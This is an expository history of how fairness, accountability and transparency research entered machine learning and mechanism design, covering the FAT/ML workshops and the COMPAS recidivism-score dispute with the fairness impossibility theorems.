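# The normative turn in computer science: how fairness, accountability and transparency entered machine learning and mechanism design

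## What the normative turn was and what came before it

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) wrote that "a recent normative turn in computer science" had brought concerns about fairness, bias and accountability "to the core of the field". By their count, researchers in two branches of computer science, machine learning and mechanism design, had held more than twenty technical workshops and conferences on fairness, discrimination, transparency and related themes in the roughly five years since the turn began. The paper started from this turn and described four roles that computing might play in social change.

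A normative claim is a claim about what ought to be, such as that a bank ought not to turn people down because of where they live. It is a descriptive claim that the bank turns down a quarter of the applicants from one city. Computer scientists had always judged programs, mostly by speed and accuracy. In the normative turn, some of them began to ask whether a program treats people fairly and to make that question part of technical research.

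Machine learning means building programs that learn rules for prediction or generation from data. A spam filter, for example, learns which words and senders predict junk from messages that users have marked as junk. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2020) points out that banks, police forces and courts now use similar methods to filter loan applicants, deploy officers and inform bail decisions. Wrongly refusing someone bail does much more harm than misfiling an email.

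Mechanism design is the mathematical study of rules for people who hold private information and may act strategically. When a city assigns school places, for example, each family knows which schools it prefers and may misstate its ranking to get its child a better place. The mechanism designer looks for an assignment rule under which no family gains by doing so. The choice of rule is also a question of justice, because it affects which children get into the good schools.

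Abebe and colleagues gave the figure of twenty-odd meetings in a single sentence, with two references as examples and no full list, and they counted workshops and conferences together. The figure covers only technical events, so it leaves out a good deal. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) mentioned several interdisciplinary gatherings: two conferences on algorithms at New York University, another at Yale and a working group at Berkeley. The count is good evidence that people were organising, but weak evidence about what everybody else in the two fields was doing.

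### Why venues matter in computer science

In computer science, a result usually becomes official when it appears at a conference, rather than in a journal as in most sciences. The standard defence of this practice is *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a memo that the board of the Computing Research Association (CRA), a North American body, approved in August 1999. David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman wrote it for universities that still counted only journal articles. They noted that a conference paper appeared in about seven months, against one to two years for a journal article, and had four or five reviewers instead of two or three. The best conferences were also generally more selective than the best journals. This applied mainly to experimentalists, who build systems and test them; theorists still turned their conference papers into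 journal articles later. CRA's *Publishing Quarks* (2009) treated the matter as settled and described the prestigious conferences as "the moral equivalent of highly selective journals in other fields".

A conference of this sort is archival, which means its peer-reviewed papers count as formal publications that a candidate can present to a tenure committee. Most papers from workshops, which are small meetings usually held alongside a conference, do not count in this way. Workshops are easy to start and let people with an unusual interest find one another. But a doctoral student who spends two years on a workshop topic still needs to get the work accepted at an archival conference, where reviewers have their own views about what counts as a result.

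The 1999 memo reflects that view. It called computer science a "synthetic" field, a term from the computer scientist Fred Brooks, and argued that because anyone can make something new, a researcher has to show that the new thing is better. Its examples of "better" were solving a problem in less time, solving a larger class of problems, using fewer resources, being more expressive, looking more appealing, and offering a totally new capability. The list was open-ended, so a reviewer could have added "fairer". But researchers had not yet agreed on how to show that one program was fairer than another, which made a paper on fairness hard to publish.

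A dedicated archival conference means more in computer science than it would in history or chemistry. It gives authors reviewers who already accept that the question is worth studying. When Chouldechova and Roth described fairness's growth from a niche topic with "a trickle of papers" into a major subfield, they cited as evidence that it now had its own archival conference.

### Values in design

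The ideas were much older than the venues. Abebe and colleagues acknowledged that scholars in several fields had studied the values in technology for decades. One field they named was science and technology studies, in which historians, sociologists and philosophers examine how technology is made and how it affects society.

One of the founding arguments came from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who maintained in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a design can settle a question of power in a community whether or not anybody intends it to. One of his cases was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onwards. It cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton, but at more than $50,000 it suited only very large farms. California had about four thousand tomato growers in the early 1960s and about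 six hundred in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as Winner knew, no one had ever alleged a plot. His point was that an engineer who looked only at cost and output would have called the machine a success. Later work on biased algorithms also relies on the idea that harm can occur without anyone intending it.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum brought the argument into computing with "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), which sorted bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, as when a lending program reproduces a bank's old prejudices. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, as when a screen has room for only ten names and shows the first ten alphabetically. Emergent bias appears only in use, as when a hospital applies a program to patients very different from the ones its designers had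 in mind. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind can leave the others in place. Removing prejudice from the data, for example, does not make the hospital's program suit patients it wasn't designed for.

Friedman reprinted the paper as the opening chapter of an edited volume on human values in design. The publisher, CSLI Publications, presented the volume as a case for making value-sensitive design "part of the culture of computer science". Value-sensitive design is a method in which designers ask from the outset which human values a system will serve or damage, and for whom. It belongs to a wider body of work called values in design. The paper *Value Sensitive Design* cited existing research on privacy, ownership, physical welfare, freedom from bias, universal usability, autonomy, informed consent and trust.

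One reasonable objection to the word "turn" is that research on ethics in computing was not new. *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* (Shilton, 2018) reviewed thirty years of it and observed that an ethical turn "hardly seems new" to people who study how humans use computers. Other writers had already announced an "ethical turn" in the design fields in 2012 and a "value turn" in engineering design in 2017. According to Shilton, papers mentioning "human values" in the digital library of the ACM, the large professional society for computing, numbered 20 in 2000, 113 in 2010 and more than 210 by 2017. That is growth of about 19 per cent a year in the first ten years and about 9 per cent a year afterwards. Scholarly publishing as a whole grows by an estimated 8 to 9 per cent a year, so the topic grew faster than publishing overall before 2010 but, as Shilton noted, not afterwards.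 The slowdown came in the years when work on fairness was supposedly growing quickly, but it may only mean that the newcomers used different words. When Shilton added "ethics" to the search and looked only at abstracts, she found more than 4,000 papers, which suggests how much such counts depend on the keyword.

According to Mulligan and colleagues, technologists had largely treated bias and values as matters for legal rules and institutional policies, outside technical design, while the newer work made them part of the design itself. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, put the older scholarship "at the margins of computer science" and judged that machine learning researchers no longer neglected fairness. Both groups drew on the older tradition themselves, which gave them some reason to think it was overlooked. The technical papers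 of the period suggest that it was.

### Discrimination and fairness as technical problems

Computer scientists already used the word "fairness", but to describe machines. In one common sense, a system is fair if any process that keeps trying to make progress eventually does. Fairness between people was a subject for lawyers, philosophers and economists, and for the researchers on testing who had been looking for formulas for it since the 1960s.

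Data miners, who search large databases for patterns, came to the problem of discrimination through civil rights law. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) asked when a rule that a program extracts from past records is discriminatory, and showed that deleting the sensitive attribute does not guarantee rules free of discrimination. They also formalised redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. The extended journal version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, explains the idea with an invented example.

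Suppose the records show that 25 per cent of people in New York get a bad credit rating, and that 75 per cent of black people in New York do. Adding race to the rule triples the rate. The analyst sets a threshold, α, and the multiple must be below it to be lawful. If α is 3, the rule counts as discriminatory.

Even with race removed from the data, a program can still find the rule that 95 per cent of people in a certain neighbourhood get a bad rating. The rule doesn't mention race, but anyone can learn from the census that 80 per cent of the people there are black. Out of a hundred residents, only five have a good rating. Even if all five are black, 75 of the 80 black residents, or about 94 per cent, have a bad rating, which is about 3.7 times the rate for the city.

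Ruggieri and colleagues also warned, as many others later did, that a program trained on historical decisions may learn old prejudices as general rules, hidden so deep in a classifier that nobody notices them. They were more hopeful about using the same methods to detect discrimination. An auditor could apply them to a bank's records and find discrimination by human loan officers, including discrimination against small groups, such as older women applying for car loans, that doesn't show up in the overall average.

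In October 2011, Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues set out a programme for this line of work in *Big data mining, fairness and privacy*, which they called a vision statement for interdisciplinary research. The signatories included legal scholars from Bologna, Rotterdam, Leiden and Tilburg as well as computer scientists. The two groups were thus setting a joint agenda on fairness three years before the first workshop on fairness in machine learning.

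A month later, a group of theorists, most of them at Microsoft and IBM, finished a paper that approached the problem differently. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, formally published in 2012, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) offered what they called "a normative approach to fairness in classification". Their motivating example came from an August 2010 *Wall Street Journal* report that a tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 groups, one of them called "White Picket Fences", and that the bank Capital One used the groups to decide which credit cards to show to whom.

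Their principle was that similar people should get similar treatment, and they gave it an exact form. For any two people *x* and *y*, let *d*(*x*, *y*) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different they are for the task at hand. Let the classifier *M* assign each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes. Then *M* is fair if, for every pair of people,

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

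where *D* measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. In a yes-or-no decision, two loan applicants at distance 0.1 may have chances of approval that differ by at most ten percentage points. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, so the practical task is to find, among all the fair classifiers, the one that costs the lender least, and the authors showed that a standard technique, linear programming, finds it efficiently. The "awareness" of the title is the knowledge of who resembles whom.

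They also explained why a simpler idea, statistical parity, falls short. It requires that the people who receive an outcome have the same demographic make-up as the population. A firm that wants to keep a minority out can meet this requirement and still treat able minority candidates unfairly. It can invite the right number of minority candidates to interview, deliberately choose weak ones, and then use their weakness as an excuse not to invite others next time.

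All of this depends on *d*, which somebody has to supply. Dwork and colleagues suggested a regulator or a civil rights organisation, wanted the measure to be public, and conceded that justifying its availability was among the most challenging parts of their framework. Chouldechova and Roth argued that people would seemingly have to solve a hard problem of fairness before they could agree on such a measure. That seems right, and much the same is true of the threshold α in the Italian work. In both cases the mathematics shows where a moral or legal judgement is needed but doesn't supply it.

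The two groups had separately reached one of the same conclusions, that hiding race or sex from a program does not stop it from discriminating, because other data reveal them. Yet the November 2011 version of *Fairness Through Awareness* cites neither the Italian papers nor Friedman and Nissenbaum. It cites the philosopher John Rawls, several economists and work on differential privacy, its authors' earlier field. Differential privacy guarantees that the answer to a database query barely depends on any one person's record, and the paper shows that its fairness condition generalises this guarantee. This connection probably helped with other theorists, who could recognise the mathematics even if the subject was strange to them.

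### Three tests for a turn

By 2012, computer science had a taxonomy of bias, a way to detect discrimination in records and a formal definition of fairness, but it had not yet taken a normative turn. People who say it later did may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as proof of the others.

The easiest thing to check is whether new venues appeared, which matters in a field organized around conferences. But a new conference may only gather people who already cared about the subject, or draw them away from the larger meetings where their colleagues might have heard them.

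As Shilton's figures show, any growth in the number of papers has to be compared with growth in the rest of the field, because nearly every topic grows when publishing does. More papers also don't necessarily mean more substance. Friedman later wrote a memo on hiring and tenure with Fred Schneider of Cornell. Wright (2015) announced it in *Best Practices in Evaluating Scholarship in Hiring, Tenure, and Promotion* with a call for "a careful distinction between quality and quantity".

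The hardest test of the normative turn is whether mainstream researchers changed what they work on. The mainstream here means the people who publish at the large machine learning and language-processing conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL. By the standard of the 1999 CRA memo, this test would also be the one that counts. According to the memo, research has impact when it changes how others work, the questions they ask or the topics they choose, and the number of people affected matters less than how fundamentally it influences their work. Fairness could gain a flourishing conference and thousands of papers without changing the work of the typical NeurIPS author.

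## The FAT/ML workshop, 2014 to 2018

On 12 December 2014, Solon Barocas of Princeton University and Moritz Hardt of IBM Research held a one-day workshop in Montreal on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML. It was part of the NIPS conference, now called NeurIPS. Hardt had co-written *Fairness Through Awareness*, and Barocas later co-wrote the 2020 paper that named the normative turn.

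In its *Call for Workshops* (2014), NIPS invited researchers to propose informal meetings and encouraged controversial issues and open problems as topics. Fairness was both controversial and an open problem. According to the *NIPS 2014 Workshop Book*, FAT/ML was one of eighteen workshops that Friday. It had one room, while the deep learning workshop had four.

### From a White House report to research questions

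The organisers took their public rationale from a White House review of "big data". President Obama announced the 90-day review in January 2014, and the working group published its findings on 1 May in *Big Data* (The White House, 2014). Much of the report concerned privacy, but the group also concluded that the new technologies could discriminate against people even when nobody intended it.

One of its examples was Street Bump, a Boston app that used a phone's motion sensor and GPS to report potholes. Poor and elderly people were less likely to carry smartphones, so the app could have sent repair crews mainly to richer neighbourhoods. The city saw the problem before the launch and gave the app first to its road inspectors, who cover all districts equally.

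A more serious example was E-Verify, the federal database that employers use to check whether new staff may work in the United States. In a 2009 evaluation, it wrongly failed at first to confirm 0.3 per cent of citizens and 2.1 per cent of non-citizens. Over five years the rate of initial mismatches fell by 60 per cent for citizens and by 30 per cent for non-citizens. The difference between the two rates shrank, but the ratio of the non-citizens' rate to the citizens' rate rose by three-quarters, so whether the system had become fairer depends on which measure one uses.

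In their call, which survives on NeurIPS's page for the workshop, Barocas and Hardt quoted the White House's request for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination" and wrote, "Our workshop takes up this call." They interpreted the request broadly, since it was a recommendation that the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and two other agencies learn to recognise discriminatory uses of data and plan how to investigate violations of the law. Elsewhere the working group asked for more research on the harm done by scores and algorithms. The organisers also wanted people to design fairer classifiers, which the working group had not requested.

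They turned the policy worry into questions that machine learning researchers could work on. The fear of discrimination became the questions of how to remove bias from a classifier while keeping it accurate, and which "formal fairness properties" are meaningful. A formal property is a condition, like the one in *Fairness Through Awareness*, that is exact enough for someone to prove a program meets it. The complaint about impenetrable algorithms became a request for classifiers that are expressive but easy to interpret. The agencies' need to catch offenders became a search for practical ways to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy.

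The organisers also asked whether a classifier could stay accurate once the public knew what it relied on. If a lender reveals that it rewards people for holding three credit cards, applicants will get three cards, and the number of cards will no longer help the lender predict who will repay.

Barocas and Hardt described fairness both as a constraint on applying machine learning and as a source of problems with "novel computational solutions". Researchers in the field were used to maximising accuracy under constraints, so a paper on fairness could now look much like any other paper. However, some of the White House's proposals had no counterpart among the questions. The working group had wanted data brokers, which compile and sell profiles of consumers, to build a common website. People could use it to learn about the brokers' practices and opt out of some uses of their data, which a better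 classifier would not let them do.

### The first programme

Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who was writing a book on these questions, described the Montreal workshop on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else was paying attention to them as far as she knew, though Pedreschi and colleagues had been publishing on discrimination since 2008. She was delighted to find people from law, policy and computer science exchanging ideas at the workshop.

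O'Neil missed the first two talks and arrived in the middle of Hanna Wallach's. Wallach was a machine learning researcher who had moved into computational social science, the use of statistical methods to study social processes. She published a near transcript of her talk as *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*. Wallach argued that people who analyse big data were uneasy about bias, privacy and inclusion because these questions seemed new to them, but that social scientists had long experience with them. She wanted the two groups to work as partners. O'Neil liked the idea but pointed out that banks and funds, unlike Microsoft or Bell Labs, had no tradition of employing social scientists.

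Michael Tschantz presented experiments that he and Anupam Datta had run on Google's advertising. They started browsers without cookies, so that each would look like a new user, and identified some of these simulated users as women and others as men. The users were otherwise identical, including in their searches. Those identified as men received far more advertisements related to jobs paying over $200,000.

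This let researchers test a system without seeing its code, but it also showed how little an outsider can establish. The advertisements were mostly for career coaching, and the advertisers may have decided that men would pay more for it. The experiment could not separate their choices from Google's. Google's algorithm and advertisers' budgets also changed constantly, so the same test might have had a different result an hour later.

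Sorelle Friedler spoke about her work with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian on repairing biased data. The three had defined precisely when the remaining details in a set of CVs no longer reveal an applicant's race, and they proposed repairing the data by ranking people within their own group and keeping only the percentile. If half the men in a pool score above 600 on a test and half the women score above 550, a man with 600 and a woman with 550 are both at the median of their group, so they count as equals after the repair.

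O'Neil gave the example of a mathematics department that wants 40 per cent of its graduate students to be women. It would rank men and women separately and make offers from the top of each list. She called this essentially affirmative action, and considered that a point in its favour. Taking the best of each group also avoids the trick that Dwork and colleagues had described, in which a firm deliberately invites weak minority candidates. But the repair treats the whole gap between the groups as an error. The method cannot test whether the gap comes from prejudice or unequal treatment, so the user has to decide beforehand that it does.

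Ed Felten and Josh Kroll worked on what lawyers call procedural fairness, which requires an authority to apply the same rules to everybody. They proposed an encrypted paper trail for an algorithm, which would produce proofs that others could check to confirm that the authority had followed the algorithm in a given case. O'Neil imagined using this for drug sentences, where it could expose a court that punished some people by different rules. A cruel rule would still pass the check if the court applied it to everyone.

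David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who spoke at the workshop, had worked with civil rights groups and policymakers in Washington. According to O'Neil, they had been an important part of the White House review and had helped to draft a set of civil rights principles for big data, which the White House report cites. They had therefore influenced the report that the organisers gave as the reason for the workshop. The report gave the organisers a good public argument for the meeting, but some of those present had already worked on the subject for years. Hardt, for example, had been publishing on fairness since 2011.

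The discussion with Robinson and Yu turned to how to persuade legislators. The participants concluded that people respond to stories about innocent victims, and decided to look for examples.

O'Neil sat on the closing panel with Rayid Ghani and Foster Provost. Provost described a program that explains the output of a more complicated one. If a model predicted from someone's Facebook "likes" that he was gay, the program would list the likes that contributed most to the prediction. The panel and the audience also argued about whether companies should have to publish their credit-scoring models, a practical version of the organisers' question about public scrutiny.

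### Lille, New York, Halifax and Stockholm

FAT/ML met four more times by 2018, usually beside a larger event.

| Edition | Date | Place | Held alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 December 2014 | Montreal | NIPS |
| 2nd | 11 July 2015 | Lille | ICML |
| 3rd | 18 November 2016 | New York | Data Transparency Lab conference |
| 4th | August 2017 | Halifax | KDD |
| 5th | 14–15 July 2018 | Stockholm | ICML |

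KDD is the largest conference on data mining. FAT/ML's changes of host conference have confused later writers. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), for example, traces the fairness research community to FAT/ML but describes the workshop as part of ICML from the start.

Barocas and Hardt took on five more organisers for the Lille workshop, all of whom had contributed to the first programme: Friedler, Kroll, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and Wallach. The second programme (ICML workshop schedule, 2015) included the data miners whom *Fairness Through Awareness* had not cited. Salvatore Ruggieri, one of the Italian pioneers, spoke about using methods from privacy research to discover discrimination, and Toshihiro Kamishima and Kazuto Fukuchi spoke about the future of fairness-aware data mining.

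Three of the shorter talks took up the first question from Montreal, about accuracy and bias. Within seven months, researchers were using the organisers' vocabulary to define their own problems. Zafar and colleagues built fairness into a classifier as a constraint. Indrė Žliobaitė examined how accuracy and fairness are related in yes-or-no decisions. Zubin Jelveh and Michael Luca asked why a classifier loses accuracy when it must not discriminate, using predictive policing as their case.

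The organisers grew more doubtful about defining fairness formally. FAT/ML's *Call for Papers* (2016) still asked for formal definitions, but also asked who decides what counts as fair when fairness becomes a program's objective, and whether there were "any dangers in turning questions of fairness into computational problems". It invited definitions of discrimination that go beyond the 80 per cent rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under that rule of thumb, a hiring test is suspect if any group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If half the white applicants pass, for example, at least 40 per cent of the black applicants should too. By this time Barocas and Wallach worked at Microsoft and Hardt at Google, so three of the six remaining organisers worked for large technology companies.

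The call for papers for the Stockholm workshop (FAT/ML, 2018) repeated the question about dangers word for word, but placed a new emphasis on causes. The organisers worried that the field's concentration on prediction hindered useful recommendations. A lender may have a model that predicts quite accurately who will default on a loan and still not know what would help that person to repay.

The workshop's website also carried *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, which offered advice to people who build software. Thirteen people wrote it, including Nicholas Diakopoulos, Friedler, Barocas and Venkatasubramanian. Its five principles were responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. In an article excerpted by The Living Library, Diakopoulos and Friedler explained that responsibility meant some identifiable person should have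 the authority to put things right quickly, and did not refer to legal liability.

Developers were to apply the principles by writing a social impact statement, reviewing it at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and publishing it when the system went live. Some of the steps were quite specific, such as checking a random sample of the data by hand and reporting the error rate, letting outsiders query the system, and calculating false positives and false negatives separately for different groups. The fairness principle was much vaguer. Developers were to avoid "discriminatory or unjust impacts", but the principle didn't define these. The authors said they had left some terms under-specified on purpose so that the principles would apply widely. As a result, a company could choose a definition of fairness that its product already met.

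### The workshops that grew up beside it

In 2016 FAT/ML met in New York, and the Workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT) took place there the next day. DAT focused on studying how data-driven systems behave in real use, as Datta and Tschantz had studied Google's.

Other organisers borrowed the acronym. Michael Ekstrand and Amit Sharma held FATREC (2017) at RecSys, the conference on recommender systems, and referred participants to FAT/ML's reading list to see how others in machine learning had handled similar problems. FATWEB (2017) covered web services and strongly encouraged submissions from outside computer science. Language-processing researchers had their own workshop, Ethics in NLP.

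The Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning also dealt with explanation, but for a different reason from FAT/ML. Its organisers wrote in ICML's description of the workshop that black-box models offer "little comfort to decision makers", and they wanted interpretable models so that people would trust and adopt them. At FAT/ML, the usual reason for opening a model to inspection was to let outsiders challenge it. Even so, when the two workshops overlapped in Stockholm on 14 July 2018, Wallach, who had helped to organise FAT/ML, was a panellist at the interpretability workshop.

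Two meetings at NIPS in 2017 widened the subject further. Machine Learning for the Developing World dealt with uses of the technology in poorer countries. Black in AI (2017) held its first event in Long Beach, California, on 8 December, with talks, posters and social gatherings. It aimed to increase the number of black researchers in the field, and contributors could present work on any part of AI. Rediet Abebe, the first author of the 2020 paper on the normative turn, and Timnit Gebru were among its co-chairs the following year, and Friedler served on the programme committee.

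By 2018, a single workshop could not meet the demand. The organisers of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI* wrote in their proposal that they and the FAT/ML organisers agreed there was more than two days' worth of material.

### Papers that did not count

According to the 2015 call for papers, reposted by the Slovenian blog Podatkovje, FAT/ML papers could be up to four pages long, plus references. Like most workshop papers, they were non-archival, so authors who wanted the work to count as a formal publication had to publish it again elsewhere. But they could try out unfinished ideas, and reviewing was quick. In 2015, authors submitted by 1 May and were due to hear back on 10 May.

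The organisers evidently saw the difficulty, and in 2016 they suggested also submitting well-developed papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data*, which several of them were editing. Otherwise, researchers had to go back to the mainstream conferences and their reviewers. Zafar and colleagues presented their fairness constraints in Lille in July 2015 and published them in 2017 at AISTATS, an archival conference on machine learning and statistics.

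When the organisers' circle founded its own conference, FAT*, the social scientist danah boyd told an internet researchers' mailing list that authors could choose whether their papers would be archival. Computer scientists needed archival publication, but she recommended the non-archival option to her readers so that they could publish in journals later.

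## The COMPAS dispute of 2016 and the theorems that followed

After the first FAT/ML workshop, participants went looking for stories about innocent people harmed by algorithms. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published several in *Machine Bias*, along with a statistical study of the program involved. The article opened with Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old black woman in Florida whom police had arrested for taking a child's bicycle and scooter. The program rated her risk of committing another crime at 8 out of 10. It gave a 3 to Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted $86 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery. Two years later Borden had faced no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

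### What the journalists measured

The program was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe. It calculates scores from the answers to 137 questions, which defendants give or officials take from criminal records. One question is whether a parent ever went to jail, and another is how many of the defendant's friends take drugs. None is about race, but the Italian data miners had found that this does not rule out discrimination. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

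Broward County, where Borden lived, used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial, but judges elsewhere saw it at sentencing. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea deal for stealing a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, threw out the deal and gave him two years in state prison. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan testified at the appeal that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months, the sentence he thought he would probably have given without COMPAS.

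A few bad predictions prove little about a program that scores thousands of people, so the journalists also tested it statistically. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they used Florida's open-records laws to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4 per cent of a random sample of 400. They counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender, because Northpointe had written in its guide that the score was meant to predict a new offence in that period.

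The main comparison covered 7,214 people, and the journalists treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their counts for black and white defendants follow.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

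Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, 805 (45 per cent) had a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants with no new arrest. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants. Counting only scores of 8 and above as predictions of a new arrest lowered the false alarm rates to 16 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, but increased the ratio between them. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and whether the person reoffended, the journalists estimated that black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

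### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, now called Equivant, analysed the same data and rejected the charge of bias. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company says the journalists chose statistics that ignored the different rates at which black and white defendants reoffend. Northpointe instead measured the share of higher-scoring defendants who reoffended. By ProPublica's own counts, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants in this group were arrested again. ProPublica had also reported these figures but had not emphasised them.

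The criminologists Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp defended COMPAS with a closely related test called calibration. A score is calibrated between two groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both. They found that COMPAS passed, so a score of 7 meant about the same risk for a black defendant as for a white one.

The two sides also argued over technique. Northpointe objected, for example, that some time intervals in one of the statistical models overlapped. ProPublica's *Technical response to Northpointe* acknowledged the overlap but reported that it did not change the results. Such corrections could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides agreed on most of the numbers. Corbett-Davies (2016) and three colleagues wrote in the *Washington Post* that the real disagreement was about what it means for an algorithm to be fair. By then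 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had cited the controversy in a ruling that still allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing.

Northpointe argued that a high score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race, which matters to a judge deciding how to interpret the score. ProPublica measured how often people who did not reoffend had received high scores, which matters to a defendant who is not going to reoffend. In Broward County, that rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

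### Why both sides could be right

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that even a better program generally cannot satisfy both the judge and the defendant when the two groups reoffend at different rates. The proof needs only four quantities, each a share of some group of people. Here, to flag someone means to predict that he or she will reoffend.

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the whole group who reoffend.
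- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags.

Northpointe's argument concerned PPV, and researchers call equality of PPV between groups predictive parity. ProPublica's concerned FPR and FNR.

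Take a group of *N* people. There are *pN* reoffenders, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all the flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

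Now suppose the program has the same PPV, 0.7, and the same FNR, 0.3, for two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates. In one group, 50 per cent reoffend. The program correctly flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders, and since 70 per cent of its flags are right, it must flag 500 people in total. The other 150 people it flags are among the 500 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 30 per cent.

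In the other group, 30 per cent reoffend. The program flags 300 people, made up of 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 90 of the 700 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is about 13 per cent. By Northpointe's standard, the program is equally reliable in both groups. But where more people reoffend, it flags more people and so wrongly flags more, out of a smaller number of non-reoffenders, which makes the false positive rate higher.

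In the Broward data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, a score with predictive parity could not have had both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for the two groups. Chouldechova called the differences ProPublica had found a direct consequence of this arithmetic.

The identity makes some gap inevitable but does not fix its size, so that claim is a little too strong. COMPAS failed to flag 48 per cent of white reoffenders and only 28 per cent of black ones. If it had missed 28 per cent of both, with the base rate and PPV for white defendants unchanged, their false positive rate would have been about 32 per cent. ProPublica found a rate of 23 per cent for white defendants and 45 per cent for black defendants. The difference in base rates therefore explains only part of the gap in false positives,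 and the rest arises because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

Chouldechova also calculated that if the designer kept PPV equal and lowered the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, the program would miss about 70 per cent of black reoffenders. She thought it might be better in some cases to let PPV differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each race. The same label would then mean a different risk for each race, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to consider race when interpreting it.

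The choice affects people's sentences. In a simplified version of Chouldechova's model, a high-risk label might add twelve months to a sentence. With the Broward error rates, among defendants who were not going to reoffend, black defendants would then serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. If the label led to help instead of punishment, the same error rates would give black defendants more help. Chouldechova therefore treated fairness as a social and ethical matter that depends on how people use a score.

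### A theorem about scores

COMPAS produces a score, which the journalists had turned into a yes-or-no prediction. Jon Kleinberg, a theoretical computer scientist, and two co-authors asked whether the conflict would disappear if one worked with the scores directly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They treated a score as a probability and stated three conditions:

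- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.4, 40 per cent reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available data show with certainty who will reoffend.

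The proof is short enough to follow with the two groups of 1,000 from before. If 100 people get a calibrated score of 0.4, their scores add up to 40, and 40 of them reoffend. Calibration therefore makes the sum of all the scores in a group equal to its number of reoffenders. Let *x* be the average score of non-reoffenders and *y* that of reoffenders. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same *x* and the same *y*, which gives two equations:

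500*x* + 500*y* = 500

700*x* + 300*y* = 300.

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so everyone who will reoffend must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many pairs of values would satisfy them. For example, everyone could be given the base rate as their score, though this would not help a judge tell one defendant from another.

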